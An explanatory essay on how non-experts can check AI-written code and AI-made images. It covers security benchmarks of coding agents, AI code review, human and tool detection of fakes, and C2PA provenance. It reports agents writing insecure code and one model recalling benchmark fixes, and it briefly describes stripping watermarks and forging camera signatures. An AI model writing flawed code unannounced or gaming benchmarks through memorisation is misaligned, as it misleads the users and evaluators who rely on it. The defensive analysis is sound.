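People who vibe code generally know that the results can be bad. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 of them in early 2026 through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The sample had 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code and tended to agree that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. Non-coders were at least as likely as professionals to agree that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems.

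Non-coders were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging. They were also more likely to say that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code, with a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale, against 2 for professionals. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. Only non-coders said they never check it.

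Like a medical chatbot's standard disclaimer, knowing that AI-written code is often flawed does not help anyone decide which program to reject.

The survey relies on self-reports, and professionals may overestimate how careful they are. Its questions were about quality in general, so a non-coder could agree that AI-written code is "fragile" without ever having heard of an access rule. All three groups also tended to agree that they test or review code carefully, but someone who had only clicked every button could honestly say so.

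The differences between groups were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how much people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it and how much they coded without AI. People who did more coding without AI still checked more often and relied less on asking the AI again, so practice seems to matter more than whether someone is called a professional.

### Working code and secure code

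Many tests of AI programming check only whether the code works. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that also checks whether it is secure. They searched the history of open-source projects and found 186 usable cases in which a programmer had written a feature with a security flaw that someone later repaired. For each case, they removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again. Much like a vibe coder's request, the prompt described what the feature should do without mentioning the flaw. The project's ordinary tests showed whether the new version worked, and tests based on the original repair showed whether it had the flaw.

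The agent that did best at writing working code, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working feature in 57% of cases, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. In one task it rewrote the password check for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Logging in worked properly and users would not notice a problem, but the check took less time for some accounts than for others, and an attacker could use the difference to work out which usernames existed.

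Warning the agent about security flaws helped surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues told it exactly what type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose to just 15.1%. When they had it identify the likely risks itself, that share was 14.5%, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

Newer models do much better. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the company gives no credit for solutions the model copied or remembered from training, and leaves out a few tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) adds results for GPT-6 Astra, and Endor Labs' *Claude Code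 with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* gives the latest figures.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original benchmark) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
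| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The last row is hard to compare with the others because Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions after finding that the model had recalled the original fixes. Removing them lowered its score for working code and probably explains much of the jump in the final column.

It makes sense to include solutions the model remembered when estimating how a user would fare, because a user doesn't care whether a solution was remembered. With those included, Endor Labs' percentages imply that Fable 5.1 produced about 168 working solutions in 179 scored tasks, and that about 74 of them were also secure. Someone who accepted everything that worked would accept all 74 secure, working solutions, but also about 94 of the 105 that were insecure or didn't work. In computer science terms, checking only whether the code works is complete but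 very unsound. The projects' tests are also more thorough than clicking around an app.

Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that a human programmer had once got wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often AI-written code is insecure in general. The original programmers would have scored zero for security, and in some cases the newer models do better than they did. For example, the home-automation program Home Assistant once had an error log that anyone on the same network could read without logging in. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 read the relevant code, found that the page would bypass the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. No other agent on the leaderboard had solved that task securely.

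The same caution applies to the popular claim that 45% of AI-written code is insecure, which comes from a 2025 study by Veracode, another security company. Vonk (2026) explains in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode gives models programming tasks in four languages, with no instruction about security, and tests the results for four kinds of flaw. By October 2026 the share of tasks with a flaw had fallen to 38%.

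That average combines very different results for different kinds of flaw. The models passed 83.7% of the tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a search box. They passed only 18% of the tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in other visitors' browsers. The overall figure depends heavily on the number of tasks of each kind, which Veracode did not give in its announcement. It is the failure rate on a set of exercises chosen to invite certain mistakes, not the chance that a particular app is unsafe.

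### Asking another AI to check

The piano teacher might not need to read code, because another AI system can do it. People already work this way. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, all three groups tended to agree that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. Lovable's built-in security scan uses language models to look for problems and can repair them automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025).

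Current models can find serious flaws. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing. OpenAI limited the model to reviewing and patching code because it considered the model's ability to attack software too dangerous.

The audit by Deng and colleagues gives a better idea of what an ordinary app owner could expect. The results are encouraging, because most of the 200 owners could have learned about a real problem without hiring anyone. The researchers used two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, so every application got four reviews. After merging duplicates, they had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another AI agent then traced each one through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live application, which left 1,287. Two of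 the researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 1,186. That is 56% of the original list and 92% of the vulnerabilities that passed the last agent's check. The reviews took an average of about 39 minutes of computing time per application, on models that are now out of date.

An AI reviewer can also present a flaw in a way that anyone can check. If it shows the teacher the pupils' names and phone numbers in a browser where nobody has logged in, the teacher can see that something is wrong without understanding databases.

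A clean report claims that no such attack exists, which the reviewer can't prove to the teacher with a demonstration. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a program will never do a particular thing, but someone must first specify that thing. Without such a proof, the teacher has to rely on the reviewer.

How far to rely on it depends on how many flaws it misses. The applications in the audit had about six confirmed flaws each. If a reviewer finds each flaw with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all six is

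q⁶.

A reviewer that finds 70% of flaws will find all six about 12% of the time, while one that finds 95% will do so about 74% of the time. Suppose the teacher has the AI repair everything on the list and then runs the scan again. If the reviewer misses the same flaws as before, the second report will be clean whether or not the app is safe, so the teacher can't use it to tell the good reviewer from the bad one.

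The teacher is in the position of Goldman's novice and has almost no track record to go on. Testers can build a track record for reviewers by giving them programs with known flaws and counting how many flaws they find. A non-programmer could use those scores if someone without a product to sell published them.

A second opinion is worth less when both reviewers tend to miss the same things. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) found that AI agents often copy flaws from the code around them. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap between agents working among secure code and those working among insecure code was 35.4%. When the researchers asked the agents to explain their choices, the agents recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. Asking an AI to review its own work is therefore well worth doing, but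 it may still miss nearly a third of such flaws. A model from a different developer might catch some of the rest.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in medicine. If the reviewer mistakenly reports a flaw, the AI can often make the unnecessary repair for very little money. The repair may break something, as happened when Zhao and colleagues asked for more attention to security, but the teacher can see when a booking form is broken. It therefore makes sense for someone who can't read code to use a reviewer that raises too many alarms rather than too few.

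The traditional alternative is to hire a person to review the code. Haynes estimates that an engineer needs half an hour to review each AI-written change, at $100 an hour. At that rate, reviewing the 156 working solutions that Endor Labs credited to Fable 5.1 would cost $7,800, while producing them and the failed attempts cost $672. Endor Labs sells automated security tools and has an interest in making human review look expensive. Even so, a teacher who changes the website every week is unlikely to pay $50 each time for a review.

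### Making the safe choice automatic

Platforms could also prevent many of these mistakes, so the owner has less to check. Wiz suggests that AI tools switch on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database, and that hosting companies look for exposed keys and unsafe settings before an app goes live.

Such a default is useful partly because it makes a mistake visible. If a database blocks every request that no rule allows, and the AI omits a needed rule, the pupils' bookings don't appear on the page, and the teacher notices at once and complains. If the database instead allows every request that no rule forbids, the same oversight exposes all the data while the site appears to work normally.

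But the AI might respond to the complaint by writing a rule that lets everyone read everything. The bookings would reappear, and the teacher would think the problem was solved. The official record about Lovable's sites describes insufficient rules, so switching on the feature is not enough. A platform could catch the most obvious cases by sending each new app the requests a stranger might send, and refuse to publish any app that returned private data.

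The platform would still need to determine which data is private. It can safely hide phone numbers from strangers by default, but the teacher has to decide whether the parents in a group class should see one another's. The teacher can do so without reading any code if the platform presents the choice in plain language and then shows what each parent would see.

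## Judging by eye whether a picture or video is real

A doctor can usually see what is wrong with bad medical advice, and a programmer can find a missing access rule, but it is less clear that anyone has a similar advantage with pictures. Nearly everyone has years of practice looking at photographs, and a good fake may contain no flaw that a trained eye could find. If experts do no better than the public, there is no verification gap, because neither group can tell by looking whether a picture is real.

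### What untrained viewers can tell

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-made video clips without sound. None of the viewers worked with AI, computer graphics or video. They got 60% right overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but the results depended heavily on how the AI had produced the clip. Viewers recognised 79% of clips in which AI had animated a still picture, 49% of those in which it had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI.

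These clips were better than typical AI output because designers made several candidates for each one and kept the best. The 43% figure also comes from only six clips.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also used deliberately hard cases. Pavão generated portraits with Midjourney v7, running each prompt several times and keeping the most realistic results. The 165 people who took the online test scored 54% on average. Pavão defends the selection by arguing that people who post AI pictures also pick their best ones, which is certainly true of anyone trying to deceive.

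In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) took one picture per prompt from each of six image generators, mixed them with real photographs, and tested 136 laypeople, who got 64.8% right. Participants caught 93% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. People therefore did about as well as guessing on fakes from the best generators of early 2026, even though nobody had selected the pictures. An overall score like 65% depends mostly on which generators the researchers included.

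It is unclear whether looking longer helps. Pavão found that slower answers were more often right, while Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 72% among the fastest fifth of answers to 61% among the slowest. People probably spend longer on the pictures they find hardest, which would hide any benefit. Tan and colleagues had also disabled zooming, so there was less to gain from a longer look.

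### Analysts and super-recognisers

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. The analysts initially scored about 72%, close to the roughly 75% that members of the public had scored on the larger collection the pictures came from. But most were not image specialists. About a third had no experience of digital forensics, and they scored 63%, while the others scored about 74%. With only about ten people in each group, this is weak evidence that experience helps.

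The analysts then had a 30-minute lesson on the flaws that AI leaves in pictures, such as malformed hands, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. To measure the lesson's effect, the researchers split the pictures into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group judged the sets in the opposite order.

Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 9 percentage points. However, their own regression results imply these scores:

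| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% (first group) | 78% (second group) |
| Set B | 68% (second group) | 73% (first group) |

Analysts who had taken the lesson scored 6 points higher on set A and 5 points higher on set B than analysts who had not yet taken it. The reported 9 points is the second group's 10-point improvement minus the first group's 1-point improvement. Both groups took the lesson, so that difference is mostly due to set A being easier. A better estimate of the gain from the lesson is about 5.5 points, the average across the two sets. The same calculation gives about 8 points for AI pictures and 3 for real ones, although the paper attributes most of the improvement to real pictures.

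The lesson does seem to have worked. Another analysis in the paper, which averages the two groups correctly, found a significant improvement in telling real from fake. The analysts took the second test straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Nobody knows how much of it would carry over to newer generators with fewer flaws, either.

Matthew Groh, who taught the lesson, explains in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) why real pictures are harder to judge. One impossible detail can show that a picture is fake, but the only sign that a picture is real is the absence of such details. The piano teacher has the same problem with a clean security report.

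Some people have a natural advantage, at least with faces. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. At telling AI faces from real ones, they beat a typical sample by 15% and a group of 89 motivated volunteers by 7%. The researchers had screened out faces with obvious flaws, and the super-recognisers seemed to notice that AI faces are unusually average. The Australian National University's summary, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), adds that some ordinary participants outscored super-recognisers.

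*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a somewhat newer generator, StyleGAN3. Without training, super-recognisers, who are unusually good at recognising faces, identified 41% of the fake faces, and typical participants identified about 30%. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, a new set of super-recognisers identified 64% after about five minutes of training, so they still took more than a third of the fakes for real people.

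ANU reports that people were consistently confident that they could spot AI faces, whether or not they were good at it. Many had learned to look for the distorted teeth and merging glasses that older generators produced. The participants tested by Tan and colleagues were also overconfident. On average, their confidence ratings implied that they expected to be right about 85% of the time, 20 percentage points above their actual accuracy. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, since they were right 82% of the time when completely certain and far less often when unsure.

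### What experts use besides their eyes

Kamali and colleagues describe an AI-generated picture, posted after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, that showed Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. The inspection settled whether the damage was real without anyone having to study the shadows in the picture.

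Investigators often can't visit the scene, but they can look for earlier copies of a picture, find out who posted it first, and compare it with other photographs of the same place. They can also examine the file for traces of editing. That takes training, but anyone can run a reverse image search.

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six free tools. Three of them are forensic platforms, which give no verdict. One of their methods, error level analysis, saves the picture again and maps how much each area changes, because a pasted-in object may have been compressed differently from its surroundings. The user has to decide whether a bright patch on the map means forgery. Real photographs can also set off these platforms' tests. In one, a vividly coloured object in the foreground set off several tests at once, and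 in another, the software mistook a building's repeated pattern for copied pixels.

The other three tools are classifiers. The user uploads a picture and gets back "real" or "fake" with a confidence score but no explanation. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the tests, and one investigator also judged pictures by eye, using only zoom.

| Method | Fakes caught | Real pictures recognised |
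|---|---|---|
| Forensically, read by an investigator | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics, read by an investigator | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify, read by an investigator | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 48% | 93% |
| An investigator's eye | 94% | 93% |

The forensic platforms were tested on a different set of pictures from the other tools, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Even a professional reading the output of InVID & WeVerify rejected most of the real pictures. A layperson would probably do worse, though the researchers didn't test that. Anyone can use the classifiers easily, but a verdict of "real" from a tool that misses half the fakes is weak evidence. All three missed all ten fakes from HeyGen, a commercial video generator, and their confidence scores could be high even when they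 were wrong.

The last row is the best evidence that a trained person can spot fakes unusually well, since the investigator beat every tool. But it is one person's score, and no laypeople judged the same pictures. Many of the fakes came from older generators, though they were not necessarily easy to spot. They included StyleGAN3 faces, which fooled most people in the study by Gray and colleagues.

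Automatic detectors can do much worse on material unlike their training data. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 95 detectors on home videos shot with phones, half of which had swapped faces. The detectors averaged 54%, while ordinary people averaged 78%. Tan and colleagues tested three specialised detectors on pictures from their own study. One detected none of the 1,200 fakes, and the best detected 9%.

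### When fakes are rare

A good detector can still mislead its user if most pictures are real. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake, and that a detector has 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of fakes) and 95% *specificity* (it passes 95% of real pictures). Both figures are higher than those of any of the six tools. The detector flags 90 of the fakes and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 real pictures, so only 90 of the 585 flagged pictures, or about 15%, are fake.

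In general, if p is the share of pictures that are fake, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance that a flagged picture is fake is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

For the same detector, the answer changes enormously with p:

| Share of pictures that are fake | Chance that a flagged picture is fake | Chance that an unflagged picture is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
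| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

Someone who runs every holiday photo in a feed through the detector is near the top of the table. A journalist who uses it only on pictures that already look suspicious, perhaps because they come from an account created yesterday, may be near the bottom and can take a flag much more seriously. Tracing a source and knowing the context therefore help even someone who relies on software, because they improve the estimate of p and can also settle the question outright.

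The detector's usefulness also depends on what people do with the pictures it flags. A person who rejects all of them accepts 10 fakes instead of 100, but also rejects 495 real photographs, or 5.5 for every fake caught. If a news agency sends the flagged pictures to an expert, the expert has to examine 585 pictures instead of 10,000.

Real tools would do worse. A tool with FaceOnLive's error rates would flag 862 pictures, 70 of them fake. Judging by eye, the laypeople in the study by Tan and colleagues would flag about 3,600 pictures and catch 65 fakes if their error rates were the same as in the test. They would probably be less suspicious if they knew fakes were rare, but then they would miss more of them.

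### Photographs as evidence

Tan and colleagues chose the kinds of pictures people submit in everyday disputes, such as a dented car, mouldy food or a receipt. Shops and insurers decide many small claims largely on such photographs, and some customers have reportedly used AI-altered pictures of damaged goods to get refunds. The researchers collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to the six generators.

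In a dispute, accepting a fake means paying for damage that never happened, and rejecting a real photograph means denying an honest customer a refund. The participants missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the real photographs. They did especially badly with real receipts, rejecting 51%. Those who explained why often pointed to creases, blurred print or a warped outline, which are normal in a photograph of a crumpled receipt. Telling people to look for strange details could easily lead them to reject even more real photographs.

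Everyday knowledge sometimes helped people spot fakes. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Four general-purpose AI models all labeled it real, citing features such as natural lighting and texture.

Those models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and are now about a year old, made very different mistakes from people. They never called a real photograph fake, but on average they missed 56% of the fakes. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their errors had been independent. As with Goldman's disciple, a second chatbot's agreement therefore adds less evidence than it might seem to.

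For 15% of the pictures, most people and most models were wrong. Tan and colleagues conclude that no method based on looking can authenticate these pictures. They propose combining trained reviewers, AI screening and signed records of where a picture came from.

The participants had only the pictures to judge by, and knew that some were fake. A court also has testimony, other exhibits, and records of who has handled the evidence. A shop can ask the customer to send the broken kettle back. The study therefore shows how little a photograph alone can prove, but not how often courts or shops reach the wrong decision.

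### Judging together

Laypeople can do better by pooling their judgements. In the study by Postiglione and colleagues, about six people separately rated each video. Individuals were right 74% of the time on a standard set of face-swap videos and 78% on the phone footage. Combining their ratings raised accuracy to 89% and 93% respectively. The researchers gave more weight to people who had done well on other videos, which requires knowing whether those videos were real.

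Pooling people's judgements removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share. Gray and colleagues note that Dunn's team found no benefit from combining typical observers' judgements of AI faces, though another study found one.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a year of posts in r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where thousands of people discuss whether a picture or video is real. Some submitters already know the answer and challenge the others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot scores how strongly the comments lean towards "AI" and reveals the answer if the submitter has supplied it.

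On 285 posts with a known answer, the community was right 72.3% of the time. Calling every post real would have been right 58% of the time. The community missed 24 of the 119 AI posts and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI. Over the year it became more likely to call real posts AI but seemed to get better at catching AI posts, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. Submitters supplied answers for only 37% of the challenge posts, and may have been more likely to do so for some kinds of picture than others.

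Elmas also used language models to classify the reasons members gave. About 70% of the comments that gave a reason mentioned something visible or audible, such as a hand or a blurred background. Only 3.9% traced the item to a source, for example with a reverse image search, but source tracing appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. The two figures come from different mixes of posts, and the rules of the guessing game discourage members from posting links that give away the answer. Still, the gap is probably because one person who finds the original can settle a discussion for everyone.

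Elmas warns that a confident but mistaken claim about a source could sway a discussion just as easily. Other members can at least open the link and compare the two pictures, which takes no training.

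## Content Credentials and labels on AI-made media

*Content Credentials* are an attempt to give each file a reliable record of its own history, which would make a picture far easier to trace to its source. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Adoption of the standard is "opt-in" (C2PA, 2025). Cameras and AI image generators can attach the record to the pictures they produce. Software then checks it, so viewers don't need to be able to spot odd shadows.

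### From a camera to a phone

For example, a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, and a reader later sees it on a phone. The camera first records statements about the picture, which C2PA calls *assertions* and which can include the time, the place and the camera model. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* describes one field that records whether the content was captured by a camera or microphone, generated by an AI, or a combination of the two. Nobody checks at this stage whether the statements are true, so the reader is trusting the camera's clock and sensors. If the camera were pointed at a print of an AI-generated picture, it would correctly record that a camera had taken the photograph.

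Next, the camera calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the picture's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can make another picture with the same hash. The camera adds the hash to the record, which ties the record to this picture. It then signs the record with a secret key. Software with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the record since. C2PA calls the signed record a *manifest*.

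But anyone can make a pair of keys, so the manifest includes a *certificate*, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to, say, a certain model of camera. Checking software accepts the certificate only if it leads back to an authority on a *trust list*. C2PA keeps an official list and runs a programme that certifies cameras, editing programs and checking tools. The reader depends on the camera maker to protect the key and on the authority to vouch only for products that deserve it. If either fails, someone has to notice and update the list.

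At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture, which changes the data, so the original hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports Content Credentials records the changes in a new manifest, which refers to the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key. The reader has to trust the program's description of the edits, since the newspaper may not publish the original for comparison. If the editor uses a program without this support, checking software will find either a mismatch or no manifest.

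The newspaper then posts the picture on a social network. Platforms often shrink and recompress pictures, which can remove the manifest or leave it with a hash that no longer matches the file. A platform could instead check the manifest when the picture is uploaded and sign a new one for its own version. If it discards the manifest, the reader has no way of knowing it existed.

If the manifest survives, the platform or a checking website can validate it. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. The software looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer has a valid certificate on the trust list, and hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The reader may then see a small "cr" badge and can tap it to read the record.

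If everything has worked, the reader knows that this is the picture the newspaper's software signed, and can see what the camera and the editing program recorded. None of this shows that the flood happened when and where the caption claims. Young and colleagues note that whether to believe the caption depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. The reader still faces Goldman's question of whom to believe, but has better grounds for thinking that the source is who it claims to be. A reader who has never heard of the newspaper gains much less.

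### Valid records with false contents

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues examined the C2PA standard, its certification programme and several checking tools. They found problems at almost every step and concluded that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

Signing keys can be stolen or misused. Someone found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI picture, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. No one should have accepted the certificate after that, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on the AI picture as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy.

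The hash may also leave out part of the file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out location data, which the standard allows so that people can remove their location later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location on a signed picture, and a certified tool displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace the timestamp that is supposed to show when a device signed a picture. A photograph of a real flood could therefore carry a valid credential with the wrong town and year, which may be as bad as a fake for someone trying to find out whether their street is under water.

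Validation accepted the Nikon forgery, but it can also reject unaltered files. A picture from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

These demonstrations show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Some of the faults can be fixed. The researchers recommend compulsory revocation checks, protection for the whole file and independent audits, since certification currently relies largely on what companies report about their own products. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporated some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

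Laypeople have particular trouble when two tools disagree about a manifest. An expert can open it and work out why, but a layperson can only guess which tool is right.

### Getting back a lost record

C2PA's security guidance states that the standard offers no protection against the complete removal of the record, called a manifest. A screenshot is enough to remove it, because the new file contains only what was on the screen. The record can show whether someone has changed the original file, but it cannot stop someone from copying the content into a new file without the record. The Washington Post nevertheless described the data as "tamperproof" in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

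A *watermark* can help recover the record. It is a pattern of changes to the picture itself, too faint for people to see but detectable by software. It holds much less information than a manifest, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that it can survive long enough to reconnect a picture with a fuller record stored elsewhere.

For example, an AI company generates a picture and adds a watermark containing an identification number. It hashes and signs the watermarked picture as usual, and keeps a copy of the manifest in a database under that number. Someone later strips the manifest from the picture and posts it. Checking software finds no manifest, so it looks for a watermark, reads the number and fetches the stored copy. Then it hashes the posted picture and compares the result with the hash in the stored manifest. If they match, the picture is exactly the one the company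 signed, and the software can show its history from the stored manifest.

If the hashes differ, the picture has changed since the company signed it. The watermark may well survive a screenshot, but it does not by itself show whether someone took a screenshot, cropped the edges or replaced a face.

Attackers can remove watermarks too. Young and colleagues cite research in which this worked almost perfectly, with little loss of quality, and they expect sophisticated attackers to defeat every current method. A person can also choose an open-source generator that adds no marks.

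In a third method, *fingerprinting*, the company calculates a "soft" hash of the picture and stores it in a database, without adding anything to the picture itself. A soft hash stays the same, or nearly the same, after small changes to the picture, so software can search the database for pictures that resemble a suspect one. Because two different pictures can produce the same soft hash, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, and they consider the method unsuitable for giving the public a firm answer.

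### What Microsoft would show the public

Young and colleagues studied what happens when a company uses manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. A manifest can be valid, mismatched or missing, and the watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results. The researchers identified 60 combinations of results and asked what a checking tool could conclude from each, assuming that the company had made and signed the picture in a secure cloud system.

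Twenty combinations gave "high confidence", meaning that the file is the same one the company signed and that nobody has changed its record. In all 20, either the picture has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash. The combinations are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean that a third of pictures would pass. For now, the most common result for pictures online is that the software finds nothing.

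They advise showing the public only high-confidence results, or at least clearly marking the weaker ones. Forensic investigators should get the weaker results, such as a watermark on an altered picture or a possible fingerprint match. Investigators know how these clues fail and can combine them with other evidence, while members of the public may treat them as conclusive.

Following this advice would deliberately widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Suppose an AI picture of a flood circulates as a screenshot, and its watermark is still readable and points to a company's record that its AI made the original. That is strong evidence that the picture is AI-made, but because the hashes don't match, a tool that followed the advice strictly would show the reader nothing. Readers would see fewer misleading labels but accept more fakes. Whether that is better overall depends on how people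 interpret the absence of a label, which Young and colleagues left to later research.

They do give good reasons for caution. They describe *reversal attacks*, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. To make a real photograph of a flood look synthetic, an attacker can use an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as tidying a patch of sky. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. If a platform shortens that record to "AI-generated", readers may dismiss the photograph as a fabrication.

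A fuller display can defeat this attack. Young and colleagues suggest showing a small copy of the original picture and marking the area that changed. A reader can then see that the edit changed only the sky and that the water was already there. Credentials mostly give laypeople a reason to trust someone, but this display gives them two pictures they can compare themselves.

In the opposite attack, the attacker takes an AI picture, removes its marks and attaches a new record that describes it as a photograph, signed with a key stolen from a real device. The signature is valid, so the only defence is to discover the theft and make checking tools stop accepting the key. The Nikon case suggests that this can take a long time. As Young and colleagues acknowledge, a "high-confidence" result is therefore only as reliable as the trust list behind it.

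Signatures on ordinary photographs are harder to trust than those on AI pictures. A large AI company can guard its signing system in a data centre, but a camera's owner may be able to interfere with its software or use its key to sign something else. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot produce high-confidence results without a specially protected chip. Phones are more secure than personal computers, whose owners can usually change any program on them. The strongest guarantees therefore apply to AI pictures that a company has openly marked as its own, not to the photographs that the newspaper's reader wants to verify.

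Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it is not a neutral judge here, but it describes the weaknesses frankly in its report. It agrees with Golaszewski and colleagues on the main one, that a valid signature can cover a false statement.

### Whether platforms show the labels

A platform can read the marks in an AI picture and show users a label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026, tested how often platforms do this. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok labelled about a third, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

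This was an improvement on Indicator's first audit, from October 2025, which covered 516 posts. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of posts than before, and Google's tools added C2PA data more consistently.

Many of the failures had a technical cause. According to IPTC, the press-industry body behind a widely used format for photo information, Meta's AI marked its images in IPTC's format, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they did not check the relevant field. Indicator notes that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Whether a picture got a label also depended on the device used to upload it, and a person scrolling past cannot see any of these factors.

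A viewer might hope that an unlabelled picture is at least more likely to be real. It is, but often not by much. If p is the share of pictures that are AI-made and d is the share of those that the platform labels, and the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake, the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose that one picture in ten is AI-made. With the rates from Indicator's audit, the results are as follows.

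| Platform | Share of AI items labelled | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| No labels at all | 0% | 10% |
| Instagram | 14% | 8.7% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 6.9% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5.3% |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 3.5% |

On Instagram, a viewer could conclude almost nothing from the absence of a label. The figures are probably worse for pictures meant to deceive, because Indicator used mainstream tools and did not try to hide anything.

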